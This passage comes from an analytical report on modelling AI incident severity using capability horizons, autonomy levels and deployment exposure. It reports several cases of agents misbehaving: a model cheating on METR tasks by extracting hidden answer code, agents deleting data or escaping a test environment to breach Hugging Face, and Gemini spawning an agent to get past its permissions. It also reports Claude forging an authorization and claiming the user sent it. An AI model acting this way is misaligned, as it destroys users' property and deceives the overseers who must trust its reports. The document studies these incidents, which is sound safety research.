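Using the logarithm of the time horizon treats every doubling as an equal step in capability, which Nguyen and Fithian doubt. They estimated how difficult each task was for 26 AI systems, without assuming a straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of the time the task takes humans. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

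This matters for incident data because the frontier was in the flat stretch for much of 2023 and 2024. Lee puts GPT-4 (March 2023) at 4 minutes and o1 (December 2024) at 40 minutes. An analyst using METR's figures would count more than three doublings in those 21 months, though the real gain in capability may have been considerably smaller.

Nguyen and Fithian also calculated an ability score for each system without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's corrected horizons did. METR's series may therefore work well as a covariate even where its minutes are misleading, because it behaves like a general ability score expressed in minutes. But an analyst who uses it this way can't take the minutes literally, so the horizon loses some of its advantage over ECI.

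If β is the same for every model, the choice of success rate doesn't affect b in the severity equation. The 80 percent horizon is then always the same fraction of the 50 percent horizon, so switching between them changes only a. METR's main method gives each model its own β, so the two horizons can give different measures of progress. Claude Opus 4.5 set a record for the 50 percent horizon, but its 80 percent horizon of 27 minutes was about the same as those of older models. Nguyen and Fithian found that a shared β predicted results on unseen tasks better by 11 of 12 measures, which is a good reason to use it here.

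### Measurements above 16 hours

METR warns that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks in Time Horizon 1.1, only five of which are that long. To find the task length at which a model's success rate drops to 50 percent, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails, and few of these remained for the best models of 2026. METR (2026) called the set "nearly saturated" in its February progress report. METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon only as "at least 16 hours".

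The human times are also least reliable for the longest tasks. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks estimated to take eight hours or more, and it used estimates for the rest.

If σ grows by a factor of 1.28 with each doubling of the time horizon, the predicted σ for Claude Opus 4.6 varies by a factor of 2.5 across its interval of 5 to 66 hours. For Claude Fable 5, a later and stronger model, the predicted σ varies by a factor of only 1.4 across its ECI interval. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), which projects the horizon trend to tasks of up to 2,000 hours, leaves out models with horizons above 16 hours. A severity model that did the same would discard the incidents that involve the newest systems. The analyst could instead record these systems' horizons as "more than 16 hours" and average the results over a range of plausible values.

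Cheating caused an even larger discrepancy for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with its standard agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 11.3 hours when counting cheating as failure, about 71 hours when excluding runs with cheating, and more than 270 hours when counting cheating as success. METR considers none of these figures reliable.

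Going from 11.3 to 270 hours is 4.6 doublings, enough to change the predicted σ by a factor of about 3. It isn't obvious which figure a severity model should use. Counting cheating as failure is reasonable for measuring how much useful work a model can do. But a model that looks for ways around its instructions may be more likely to cause a serious incident, and this rule lowers its index value for that behavior. METR thinks test prompts can influence how often a model cheats, so the rate may differ in ordinary use. It would be better to record cheating as a separate covariate than to let it change the horizon.

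METR doesn't measure every model, either. Its results page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a horizon, and Time Horizon 1.1 started with new estimates for only 14 of the 33 models in the earlier version. In its September 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) tested capabilities with five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly. The series begins with GPT-2 in 2019, four years before Epoch AI's table of scores, but the only models from before 2023 in the combined trend are GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. These data are enough to estimate a rough frontier value but not to assign values to the models implicated in incidents. Many of those models are cheaper products or image and voice generators that METR has no reason to test.

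Comparisons between developers are easier because METR runs the tests itself instead of collecting companies' own results. It still has to choose agent software for each model, and that choice can affect the measured horizon. When METR changed its testing software, GPT-4o's horizon on the same tasks fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes, although other models changed less or improved.

METR has also tried a measure in dollars, called the expenditure horizon. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes it as the budget at which an AI agent and a human produce the same improvement. In METR's trial, six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model, and their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. This measure doesn't require sorting attempts into successes and failures. But the results come from a single research problem, and they measure the cost of useful work,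 which has no direct connection to the cost of an accident.

### Long tasks and large losses

The case for using time horizons in a severity model is that longer unsupervised work gives errors time to accumulate. A programmer can check an agent's rewrite of one function in a few minutes, but an agent that spends a day restructuring a company's database may make a mistake in the first hour and build the rest of its work on it.

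A time horizon describes how difficult a task is, using the time it takes a person as the scale. METR says it is not the length of time an agent can act on its own, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. It also doesn't directly measure how long people leave agents to work unsupervised, which is a matter of autonomy.

Under METR's definition, a thousand separate one-hour problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. An agent that pays invoices could run unattended for a month, making thousands of payments, without doing anything that takes a person more than five minutes. Even with a short time horizon, it could cost the company millions by applying a single mistaken rule.

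Large losses can also come from one brief action. A person can delete a customer database or send money to the wrong account in seconds, while an agent that fails at the four-hour task of training an image model has usually wasted only some computing time. Severity in these cases depends on what the agent has access to and whether anyone can undo what it did.

The effect of a longer horizon on severity depends on whether people assign the agent longer tasks. If they don't, a longer horizon can reduce harm. On the curve for Claude Opus 4.5, the chance of failing at a one-hour task is about 29 percent. If the horizon quadruples and β stays the same, this falls to 15 percent. But if a company using the agent then assigns it four-hour tasks, the failure rate returns to 29 percent, and each failure affects four times as much work.

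METR's tasks also differ from the situations in which large accidents happen. According to METR's own list of differences from real work, quoted in Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, very few of the tasks are "punishing", few require careful use of a limited resource, and none involve other autonomous agents. These choices make the tests practical to run and score, but they leave out most of the conditions that turn an error into a disaster. An agent could therefore have a long time horizon without anyone knowing how it behaves when a single mistake is irreversible.

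Agents do worse on ordinary work, too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents completed 46 percent of research tasks requiring two to four hours of human work in October 2026, up from 23 percent in March. Success rates ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing code for the systems that run finished models. Naam calculates 80 percent horizons of about 16 minutes for OpenAI's internal work and 9 minutes for Google's. METR-style estimates based on ECI are 33 and 41 times as long.

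A gap of this kind would matter less for a severity model than for a forecast of which jobs AI can do. If real horizons were always a thirty-third of the benchmark figures, the logarithm would be about five units lower for every model, and the fitted value of a would absorb the difference. But the gap doesn't seem to be constant. Naam finds that OpenAI's real horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolating METR's trend would suggest. If that continues, a severity model fitted to past benchmark horizons would overestimate the growth in σ. However, Naam's figures depend on adjustments for ambiguous or impossible tasks, and they cover only research and engineering at two AI companies.

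Software is only one source of incidents. METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields but very different absolute horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. In some fields the measure does not work because the time a task takes humans is only weakly related to whether AI succeeds. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own finding of this for video understanding, and a later study that found it across a broad range of work tasks. A software horizon is a plausible covariate for losses caused by coding agents, but there is little reason to expect it to explain harm from medical advice, companion chatbots or deepfakes.

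### Cyber horizons

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has estimated time horizons for cybersecurity tasks alone. These estimates relate more directly to one type of harm, cyberattacks. An attacker breaking into a company has to find a weakness, exploit it, gain further access and locate something valuable, and each step depends on the one before. This is a long task in METR's sense, so a model with a short horizon would probably fail partway through.

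A cyber horizon also has an advantage over Epoch AI's cyber index. Epoch AI rescales that index to match the overall pace of its general index, whereas a horizon is measured in hours and doesn't need rescaling. If the cyber horizon doubled every four months and the general horizon every six, the ratio of the cyber horizon to the general one would quadruple in two years, and an analyst could see this in the data.

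The 50 percent horizon is more relevant to deliberate attacks than to accidents, because attackers can often fail and try again. But retrying helps less than it did in the earlier hacking tool example, which treated the attempts as independent. In METR's data, repeated runs of the same task mostly end the same way, so an agent that has failed four times is likely to fail again, and an attacker does better by trying many different targets.

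The number of targets is also the main reason a cyber horizon may explain the rate of serious attacks better than their severity. If a model can complete a 20-hour intrusion, the loss still depends on whether the victim is a small shop or a payment processor, and on how many other companies use the same vulnerable software. Simple attacks can also be costly. Sending a million fraudulent emails is a very short task repeated a million times, and models have had the necessary horizon for years.

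If nobody is monitoring the test target, the measured horizon will overstate what the model can do against a bank whose security staff can interrupt the intrusion halfway. The horizon may be about right for a server that nobody has checked in months.

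## Level of autonomy

An agent's level of autonomy is the extent to which it acts without anyone's involvement. A time horizon measures how long a task a model can finish, whereas autonomy depends largely on what the people running the model allow. For example, a bank can require a clerk to approve every payment a highly capable agent makes. Knight Capital's trading program would score very low on a capability index but near the top of an autonomy index, because it placed orders without anyone approving each one. The autonomy score fits the size of the loss much better.

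### Autonomy as a design choice

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without user involvement. The paper treats autonomy as a decision that developers can make separately from capability. To illustrate this, it describes an agent asked to help a user understand how generative AI has affected the US economy. The request, model, tools and computer stay the same, and only the user's role changes. At the lowest level, the user plans the research and the agent suggests search terms or summarizes a report when asked. At the third level, the agent plans and carries out the research, and asks the user which topics to explore further.

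Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to act and which depends on the agent's tools. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency even if it runs all day with nobody watching. Another agent might browse the web, run code and edit files but ask its user for feedback as it works, which gives it more agency and less autonomy. The calculator agent can do little direct damage however poorly people supervise it, so a severity model needs at least two variables for what the agent can change and who checks its actions first.

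The analyst has to find the level of autonomy of the system involved in each incident. The highest level available at the time is useless as a covariate because anyone can let an agent run unsupervised, so it is at the top of the scale on almost any date.

### Three scales and one incident

*Defining AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes autonomy scales that grade how well the agent performs tasks, the agent's role, or the user's role. A scale based on performance is another capability index. The two kinds of role-based scale are easy to confuse because they use the same words. In a scale based on the agent's role, level 2 is "consultant" and level 3 is "collaborator". Feng and colleagues grade the user's role, and in their scale these two labels are swapped. A database entry that recorded only "consultant" could therefore mean an agent that acts when asked or one that leads the work.

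These are the five levels of Feng and colleagues:

| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work, with help from the agent on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives advice and preferences while the agent leads |
| 4 | Approver | Approves actions only in specified risky situations |
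| 5 | Observer | Can only monitor |

The standards body SAE International defines driving-automation levels from 0 to 5, based on how the driver and the car divide the work. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must supervise constantly. At Level 3, the driver can look away but must take over when alerted. At Level 4, the car needs no driver under specified conditions, such as within one city, and at Level 5 it needs none anywhere. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) cites these levels as an example of how a graded scale can anchor regulation, though it uses Feng and colleagues' levels for AI agents.

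The third scale is a field in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Its values range from "no-action autonomy (human support)" through "low-action autonomy (human-in-the-loop)" to "high-action autonomy (human-out-of-the-loop)".

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to maintain its customer records. The agent normally asks for approval before deleting anything, and the company requires employees to watch it work. An employee asks it to remove duplicate records, switches on automatic approval and goes to lunch. The agent deletes 200,000 records that were not duplicates, and the company loses $2 million.

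| Scale | As designed | As used that day |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | 4 (approver) | 5 (observer) |
| Driving levels | 2 (person supervises) | 2 (person supervises) |
| OECD field | Low (human in the loop) | High (human out of the loop) |

The driving level describes what the design expects of the person, so a Level 2 car is still Level 2 when its driver falls asleep. Feng and colleagues' definition also refers to design, which favors a 4, but the developer built the automatic-approval setting too, so a coder could defend a 5. Someone coding the OECD field from a news story about an agent that wiped a database would probably choose the highest value. The same facts therefore fall in the lower half of one scale and at the top of another.

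The scales would again give different results if a second AI agent had approved the deletions. Feng and colleagues allow the user to be an AI, so the level would be 4 on their scale, but on the OECD's scale there would have been no human in the loop.

A single autonomy level also doesn't show which decisions the agent made. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) distinguishes four kinds of authority: carrying out a task, dividing it into steps, starting it, and changing how people and AI work together. In the example, the agent had the authority to carry out the task and divide it into steps, while the employee started it and changed the approval setting.

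The OECD's entries show how unreliable such codes can be. Of 17 entries dated 12 November 2026, 11 had an autonomy value. An entry about North Korean hackers who used deepfakes to steal more than $400 million in cryptocurrency had the lowest value, "no-action". An entry about a network that spread political deepfakes in Canada had the next value up, although people used the technology in much the same way. Two entries about AI glasses and suspected cheating in exams had the highest value, even though a person has to wear the glasses and write down the answers.

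Four of the five entries with the highest value were hazards in which no harm had yet occurred, while all six with lower values were incidents. One day's entries are weak evidence, but an analyst who used this field could easily find that severity falls as autonomy rises. The OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) has no autonomy value, even though it covers more than 300 reports of AI systems escaping their users' control or ignoring instructions, where the field would matter most.

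Autonomy may help explain the severity of accidents involving agents, but it can't explain much about the severity of misuse such as deepfake fraud. A person usually decides what to do with a deepfake, so its autonomy value should be low whether the fraud costs $15,000 or $400 million.

### Measuring autonomy in use

Developers can measure how much autonomy people give agents, rather than assign autonomy levels to products. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) does this with data from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and from the public API that other companies use to access its models.

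Anthropic measured how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one stretch in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It rose smoothly across model releases, which suggests that better models were not the only cause. It declined somewhat after mid-January.

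That decline helps a severity model because it makes the measure easier to distinguish from the date. But the length of an unsupervised stretch also depends on the model's speed. A faster setting for Claude Opus 4.6 produces output 2.5 times as quickly, so a 45-minute stretch could shrink to as little as 18 minutes without more supervision.

Approval settings can mislead too. People who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it act without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent among those who had used it 750 times. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. An index based only on approval would class experienced users as less careful, although many had probably switched from checking each step to watching for problems.

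For the API, Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls, each a single action such as running a command or sending a message. Claude rated each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, and Anthropic averaged the ratings over groups of similar actions. These are some of the groups it lists as examples of high risk or high autonomy:

| Action | Autonomy | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Routine checks of a system's status | 8.0 | 1.1 |
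| Cryptocurrency trading for profit | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Installing fixes in live web applications | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 2.9 | 4.8 |

Because Anthropic picked extreme cases, the table can't show how risk and autonomy relate overall. It does show that people sometimes give agents the most freedom where little can go wrong. A person appeared to be involved in some way in about 73 percent of all calls, and 0.8 percent of calls, or roughly 8,000 in the sample, appeared irreversible. Human involvement was less common on highly complex tasks (67 percent of calls) than on the simplest (87 percent).

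These figures are very uncertain. Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true shares are probably lower. Anthropic also can't see whether a customer's employees check the results later, or whether a trade or a theft of data is real or part of a test. It considers the ratings more meaningful for comparing actions than as absolute values.

Data of this kind could still show how much use occurs at each level of autonomy, which incident databases do not record. Suppose 27 percent of use has no human involvement but accounts for 60 percent of severe incidents. The rate of severe incidents per unit of use would then be about four times as high without human involvement as with it. An analyst with only the incident reports could not calculate this ratio, because they would not know the 27 percent.

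The UK AI Security Institute studied 177,000 tools that agents can use. Drawing on that study, Matias and Zhang (2026) write in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that half of downloaded agents were designed for unconstrained environments. Most of those agents could take actions such as browsing the web or controlling a computer. An analyst can establish what a tool permits before an incident and without a developer's private logs. But a download doesn't show whether anyone used the tool, which account they connected it to, or whether they required approval.

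### Write access and approval

The argument that autonomy affects severity is simpler than the one for capability. If the agent in the earlier example can only read the customer records, its mistake produces a wrong list of duplicates. If it can delete records but needs approval, an employee may notice that 200,000 is far too many. If it can delete them without approval, the same mistake by the same model destroys the records.

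Approval can reduce the rate of incidents and their severity. If the employee catches half of all mistakes regardless of size, the rate λ halves, and σ and ξ stay the same. If large mistakes are easier to notice, approval also thins the tail. With ξ at 0.5, a loss ten times as large is about 100 times less likely far out in the tail. If a mistake ten times as large is also ten times less likely to get past the employee, such a loss becomes about 1,000 times less likely, which lowers ξ to 0.33. Removing the approval step would raise ξ back to 0.5.

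*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes real cases that fit this argument. Google's Antigravity coding agent misread an instruction to clear a cache and deleted everything on a user's drive, including years of photographs, without asking for confirmation. An agent in charge of a cryptocurrency treasury sent tokens worth about $270,000 to a stranger who had asked for far less. At Amazon's cloud-computing business, a coding agent decided to delete and recreate an environment, which caused a 13-hour outage. A check by a competent person would probably have prevented all three.

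But nobody ran the same agents on the same tasks with tighter permissions, so these cases can't show how much difference the permissions made. A comparison across companies could even make autonomy appear to reduce severity, because companies may remove the approval step mainly for harmless work such as status checks, where incidents are mild. A more convincing test would run one agent repeatedly on copies of a company's databases, with and without approval, and compare the cost of repairing the damage.

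### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI security evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 agents cooperated in the attack, according to the Arab48 news report *تزايد حوادث فقدان السيطرة على أنظمة الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). Matias and Zhang attribute the breach to insufficient safeguards in the evaluation.

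This incident is hard to code usefully for autonomy. The agents presumably didn't need approval for each step, so they would be at or near the top of Feng and colleagues' scale, and their access would be coded as limited to the test environment. Many evaluations that harmed nobody would fit the same description. Here the limits on access failed, so a covariate for their strength would have been more informative than the level of autonomy. Coding the agents' access by what they eventually reached would be circular, because what they reached is part of the outcome.

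The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) has a scale for events of this kind. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* places the Hugging Face incident at Level 2, along with incidents reported by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. IST's *AI Loss of Control Risk* defines Level 1 as warning signs that appear only in research, and Level 2 as isolated incidents in real use or several research findings that point to the same problem. The scale is meant to track overall danger. Using it to predict severity would be circular, because the definition of Level 4 includes measurable harm.

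### The Loss of Control Observatory

The Loss of Control Observatory has the largest collection of incidents in which AI systems act against their users' intentions. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, runs it with funding from the UK AI Security Institute. Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe its prototype, which searched the social network X for posts with screenshots of AI conversations or links to them. They looked for scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, and for related behavior such as ignoring an instruction or lying to a user.

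The search found 3,391,950 posts between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026. A cheap language model removed obviously irrelevant ones, leaving 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored each remaining post from 0 to 9, and 895 scored at least 5. Many of these described the same events, and 112 were about one agent that deleted a user's emails. Merging the duplicates left 698 incidents.

The number of incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first 32 days to 319 in the last 32. Posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7-fold, and negative posts about AI in general 1.3-fold, so more talk about AI may explain some of the rise but doesn't seem to explain all of it. Shaffer Shane and colleagues estimate that incidents grew by about 47 percent a month, but their model with controls for both kinds of post implies only about 27 percent.

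The observatory has no count of how many times agents ran without incident, so its data can't show whether they misbehaved more often per task. A 4.9-fold rise over the four months between the two periods means a doubling about every 52 days. According to Anthropic, the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February 2026. If agent use in general grew that fast throughout the period, it could account for the entire increase. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that wider use, heavier use and changes in reporting are all possible explanations.

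The 0 to 9 score is an even bigger obstacle to modeling severity, because it rates the strength and credibility of the evidence that an AI system really behaved this way. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7 and one scored 8. A tail fitted to these scores would describe how rare convincing evidence is. The wording of the scale also mixes severity with strength of evidence, since an incident needs more severe or more clearly strategic behavior to score 8 instead of 7.

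The incident with the highest score shows the difference. After a volunteer maintainer rejected an agent's proposed change to matplotlib, a widely used software library, the agent published a blog post attacking him. The harm was real but limited. The gravest harm that Shaffer Shane and colleagues discuss, a murder-suicide that a lawsuit links to conversations with an OpenAI chatbot, can't have scored above 7.

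Claude also gave each post a harm rating, which would be more relevant. Its instructions define seven levels, from None to Catastrophic, but the output format accepts only five of them, omitting Very Low and Catastrophic. Several levels depend on how much work it took to fix the harm, and they aren't tied to amounts of money. Shaffer Shane and colleagues don't report how many incidents received each rating, only that most harms were limited, minor or easy to reverse, with a few moderately severe exceptions.

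They checked the evidence score on 52 posts. Two experts had an agreement of 0.70, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and Claude Opus 4.6 had an agreement of 0.77 with the experts' consensus. That is respectable, but they chose Claude as the best of nine models on the same 52 posts, so its result is probably somewhat inflated. They report no such check for the harm rating.

Later counts are higher in total but harder to interpret. Eastern Eye (2026) put the total for the year at more than 1,600, with most cases posted by software developers. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) reported more than 300 incidents for July 2026, almost twice as many as in June. But the prototype had already found 319 in the 32 days to 12 March. Either the number fell in the spring and then recovered, or the observatory's method changed so much that the two series aren't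 comparable.

Arab48 adds that most recorded incidents caused no great harm, but that a growing share received the more serious ratings, especially for deception and misalignment. That growth isn't evidence of larger losses. In one case from August, an agent removed a stranger from the waiting list for a gym class to make room for its user, which is troubling behavior but did trivial harm. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalog of 44 cases, similarly scores how far an agent exceeded its intended scope and how much it concealed, but not the harm it caused.

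### Coding autonomy from incident reports

An analyst using autonomy as a covariate will usually have to code it from incident reports. As with severity ratings, the steps between levels need not be equal, and going from operator to collaborator may matter far less than going from approver to observer. Entering the level as a number assumes that every step multiplies σ by the same factor. Estimating each step separately avoids this assumption but requires many more incidents. In the earlier example, detecting a doubling of σ took about 50 threshold exceedances in each of two groups. If σ doubled at every step, five levels would need about 250 exceedances, spread evenly across the levels.

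Two yes-or-no questions would be more practical: whether the system could make changes that are hard to undo, and whether a person had to approve them. Coders would still make mistakes. If the true σ were twice as large without approval, half of the incidents had no approval, and coders misclassified 20 percent of each group, the estimated σ would be only about 1.5 times as large without approval.

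The recorded permissions may also be wrong, because AI systems don't always stay within the deployer's settings. In one case in the observatory's data, Google's Gemini was only supposed to plan changes to some code, but it reportedly started a second agent that had permission to make them. In another, Claude wrote a message authorizing itself to deploy a website and later claimed that the user had sent it. Someone classifying these incidents from the settings or the message log would record more supervision than there was.

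Coding the level of autonomy after the harm is known can make autonomy appear to affect severity when it doesn't. Suppose 40 percent of both severe and mild incidents had no approval step, so approval is unrelated to severity. Coders who know that an incident was severe may assume that nobody was checking. If they wrongly code a quarter of the severe incidents with approval as having none, 55 percent of severe incidents will appear to have had no approval, compared with 40 percent of mild ones. The odds that an incident is severe would then seem 1.8 times as high without approval.

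One remedy is to have someone remove the outcome from each report before another person codes the permissions. This is difficult when the only source is a news story about the damage. A record from before the incident would be better. Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates, in which an independent body would describe how an agent behaves and at what level it operates. A certificate would establish the intended level in advance, but an analyst would still need the deployer's logs to learn whether an employee had switched on automatic approval.

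## Scale of deployment

The scale of deployment is how much AI systems are used. It can rise while the systems and their permissions stay the same. If ten times as many companies adopt the invoice-paying agent from the earlier example, there will be more mistakes, but the typical mistake need not cost more. Deployment therefore usually belongs in the equation for the rate λ, not in the equations for σ and ξ. More deployment can still increase the worst loss on record, and an analyst who overlooks this will mistake growth in use for growth in severity.

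### Exposure as an offset

Exposure is the amount of use during which incidents can happen. If every unit of use carries the same risk, the equation for the rate becomes

λ = E × exp(c + dx), or log λ = log E + c + dx

where E is the exposure and x the capability index. Statisticians call log E an offset, meaning a term whose coefficient the analyst fixes at 1 instead of estimating. The coefficients c and d then describe incidents per unit of use.

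Suppose 40 incidents pass the threshold in a year with 10 billion messages, and 120 do so in a later year with 60 billion. The count triples, but the rate halves from 4 to 2 incidents per billion messages. If x rose by one unit between the two years, a model without an exposure offset gives a d of 1.10, while a model with the offset gives −0.69. Including the offset therefore changes the estimated effect of capability on the frequency of serious incidents from an increase to a decrease.

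Fixing the coefficient at 1 assumes that doubling the use doubles the incidents. Incidents may grow more slowly than use if developers fix the faults that early users find, or faster if later users bring riskier tasks. An analyst can instead enter log E as an ordinary covariate and estimate its coefficient from the data, but c and d then no longer describe a rate per unit of use. Researchers in other fields often make this choice without discussing it. *Airport-level runway-incursion rates normalized by movements* (2026) reports that almost all earlier airport-level studies of runway incursions (aircraft, vehicles or people wrongly on a runway) either compared raw counts or entered traffic as an ordinary covariate.

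An analyst who models only the sizes of the exceedances does not need exposure figures, because the rate enters the likelihood as a separate factor. To forecast losses, however, the analyst does need them, because the chance of a $1 billion loss next year depends on the number of incidents.

### Measures of use

For most types of AI harm, figures on deployment either don't exist or aren't public, as Mengesha and colleagues point out. The available substitutes all have faults. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* discusses the faults of using users, tokens and spending, and *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) discusses the faults of using miles driven.

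| Measure | What it misses | What can distort its trend |
|---|---|---|
| Active users | How much each person uses the product, and most business use | Some companies count weekly users and others monthly users |
| Messages | Work that agents do between messages | People may ask for more in each message |
| Tokens | Whether the output could cause any harm | Reasoning models use many more tokens per task |
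| API spending | Consumers, and models that companies run themselves | The price per token falls |
| Miles driven | Traffic, weather and type of road | Companies change where they drive |

Token counts may be the hardest of these measures to interpret, even though they look the most precise. A reasoning model can use orders of magnitude more tokens than an older model for a slightly better answer. Google's total is also especially high because the company runs AI on every search. Spending, by contrast, can understate growth in use. If spending doubles while the price per token halves, use has quadrupled. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* doesn't correct for falling prices, because businesses use a changing mix of cheap and expensive models whose prices have fallen at different speeds.

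Nobody can count the users of a model that anyone can download. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) averages four public signals for each family of models, including software installations and model downloads. Leaving out any one signal moved no model more than three places in the ranking. But download counts don't show how many people each download serves, which may be a million or none. For deepfake tools, Abraham and colleagues used eight projects' stars on the code-hosting site GitHub, and halved the weight of each star every two years. Stars are bookmarks, so they show interest in a tool more than use of it.

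Miles driven are a better measure because an autonomous vehicle can crash during any of them. However, Lin and colleagues stress that exposure differs between a mile on an empty suburban road and a mile in a busy city. Companies also tend to hold the best mileage figures. Researchers could compare Waymo's crashes over 7.14 million miles with those of human drivers because they had the company's mileage, which public crash databases lack.

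The right unit for measuring deployment depends on the harm. Mengesha and colleagues define exposure as the opportunity for harm to occur. Their study of chatbots and self-harm therefore counts only conversations in which US users seek support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and excludes unrelated ones such as requests for recipes. Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate if experts can't agree on one to within two orders of magnitude.

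The choice of unit can affect how airports rank by runway-incursion rate. Training flights that circle an airport account for many pilot errors, and controllers count them separately from other traffic. *Airport-level runway-incursion rates normalized by movements* reports that ignoring such differences can move an airport several places in a ranking without changing the national rate. A comparison of AI developers could go wrong in the same way if one company's users mostly chat and another's mostly run agents.

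### Larger records without a change in severity

Suppose the severity distribution never changes and only the number of incidents grows. The largest of n exceedances will typically be close to the loss that one exceedance in n passes. Solving the generalized Pareto formula for that loss gives

largest loss ≈ threshold + (σ/ξ) × (n^ξ − 1)

For large n, this grows roughly as n^ξ. With ξ at 0.5, 100 times as many incidents therefore produce a maximum about 10 times as large. The table keeps the threshold and σ at $1 million:

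| Exceedances on record | ξ = 0 | ξ = 0.5 | ξ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $3.3 million | $5.3 million | $13 million |
| 100 | $5.6 million | $19 million | $210 million |
| 1,000 | $7.9 million | $62 million | $3.3 billion |
| 10,000 | $10 million | $199 million | $53 billion |

In the last column, the worst AI loss rises from millions to tens of billions of dollars, even though individual incidents become no more dangerous. The largest loss also varies widely by chance. With 100 exceedances and ξ at 0.5, it falls between about $11 million and $87 million 90% of the time.

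Growth in use also makes new severity records common. If the distribution of severity stays the same, every incident has the same chance of being the largest, so the chance that the latest year holds the record equals that year's share of all incidents so far. When incidents double every year, the latest year has about half of them and therefore about an even chance of setting a new record.

An analyst can look for a real change in severity by comparing the share of exceedances that pass a higher cut-off. In the middle column, about one exceedance in 30 costs more than $10 million, whether the record holds 100 incidents or 10,000. More use of the same kind doesn't change that share, but a rise in σ or ξ increases it.

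### Rare behavior at deployment scale

Developers may test a model on a few thousand requests before release, while users will send billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) develops a way to predict how bad the worst of those requests will be.

For each test request, the forecasting method estimates the probability that a single answer shows the unwanted behavior, such as giving instructions for making chlorine gas. A request with a probability of one in a million would look safe in any ordinary test. The method then takes the ten highest probabilities in the test set, plots them on a scale where the tail should be close to a straight line, and extends the line to rarer requests.

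For example, suppose one request in 100 has at least a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behavior, and one request in 1,000 has at least a 1-in-10,000 chance. The negative logarithm of the probability has fallen by a third, and the method assumes that it falls by a third with each further tenfold increase in requests. Without any change to the model, one request in 10,000 would then have at least a 1-in-460 chance, and one in 100,000 at least a 1-in-60 chance.

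Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using 100 to 1,000 test requests to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time and too low 34 percent of the time. Across all their experiments, the simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than the tests and fell far short of billions of requests.

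They also found that the total risk can be high even if no single request is likely to succeed. If a million requests each have a one-in-a-million chance, the probability of at least one success is 63 percent. The number of requests therefore affects how often harm happens, but the method doesn't estimate how large the harm would be, and a probability, unlike a loss, can't exceed 1.

The forecasts assume that deployment brings more requests of the same kind. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, predicting the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts for a set of 2,050 was too low by a factor of about 60.

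They say this can happen because the tail is heavier than a straight line allows or because the test lacks a rare kind of input. If one prompt in 100 million makes a model comply with a request it should refuse, a million test prompts will probably include none, while ten billion real ones will include about 100. Incident records have the same weakness, because wider use brings new kinds of users and tasks, and a tail fitted to the old mix of incidents may be too thin for the new one.

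### Incidents per unit of use

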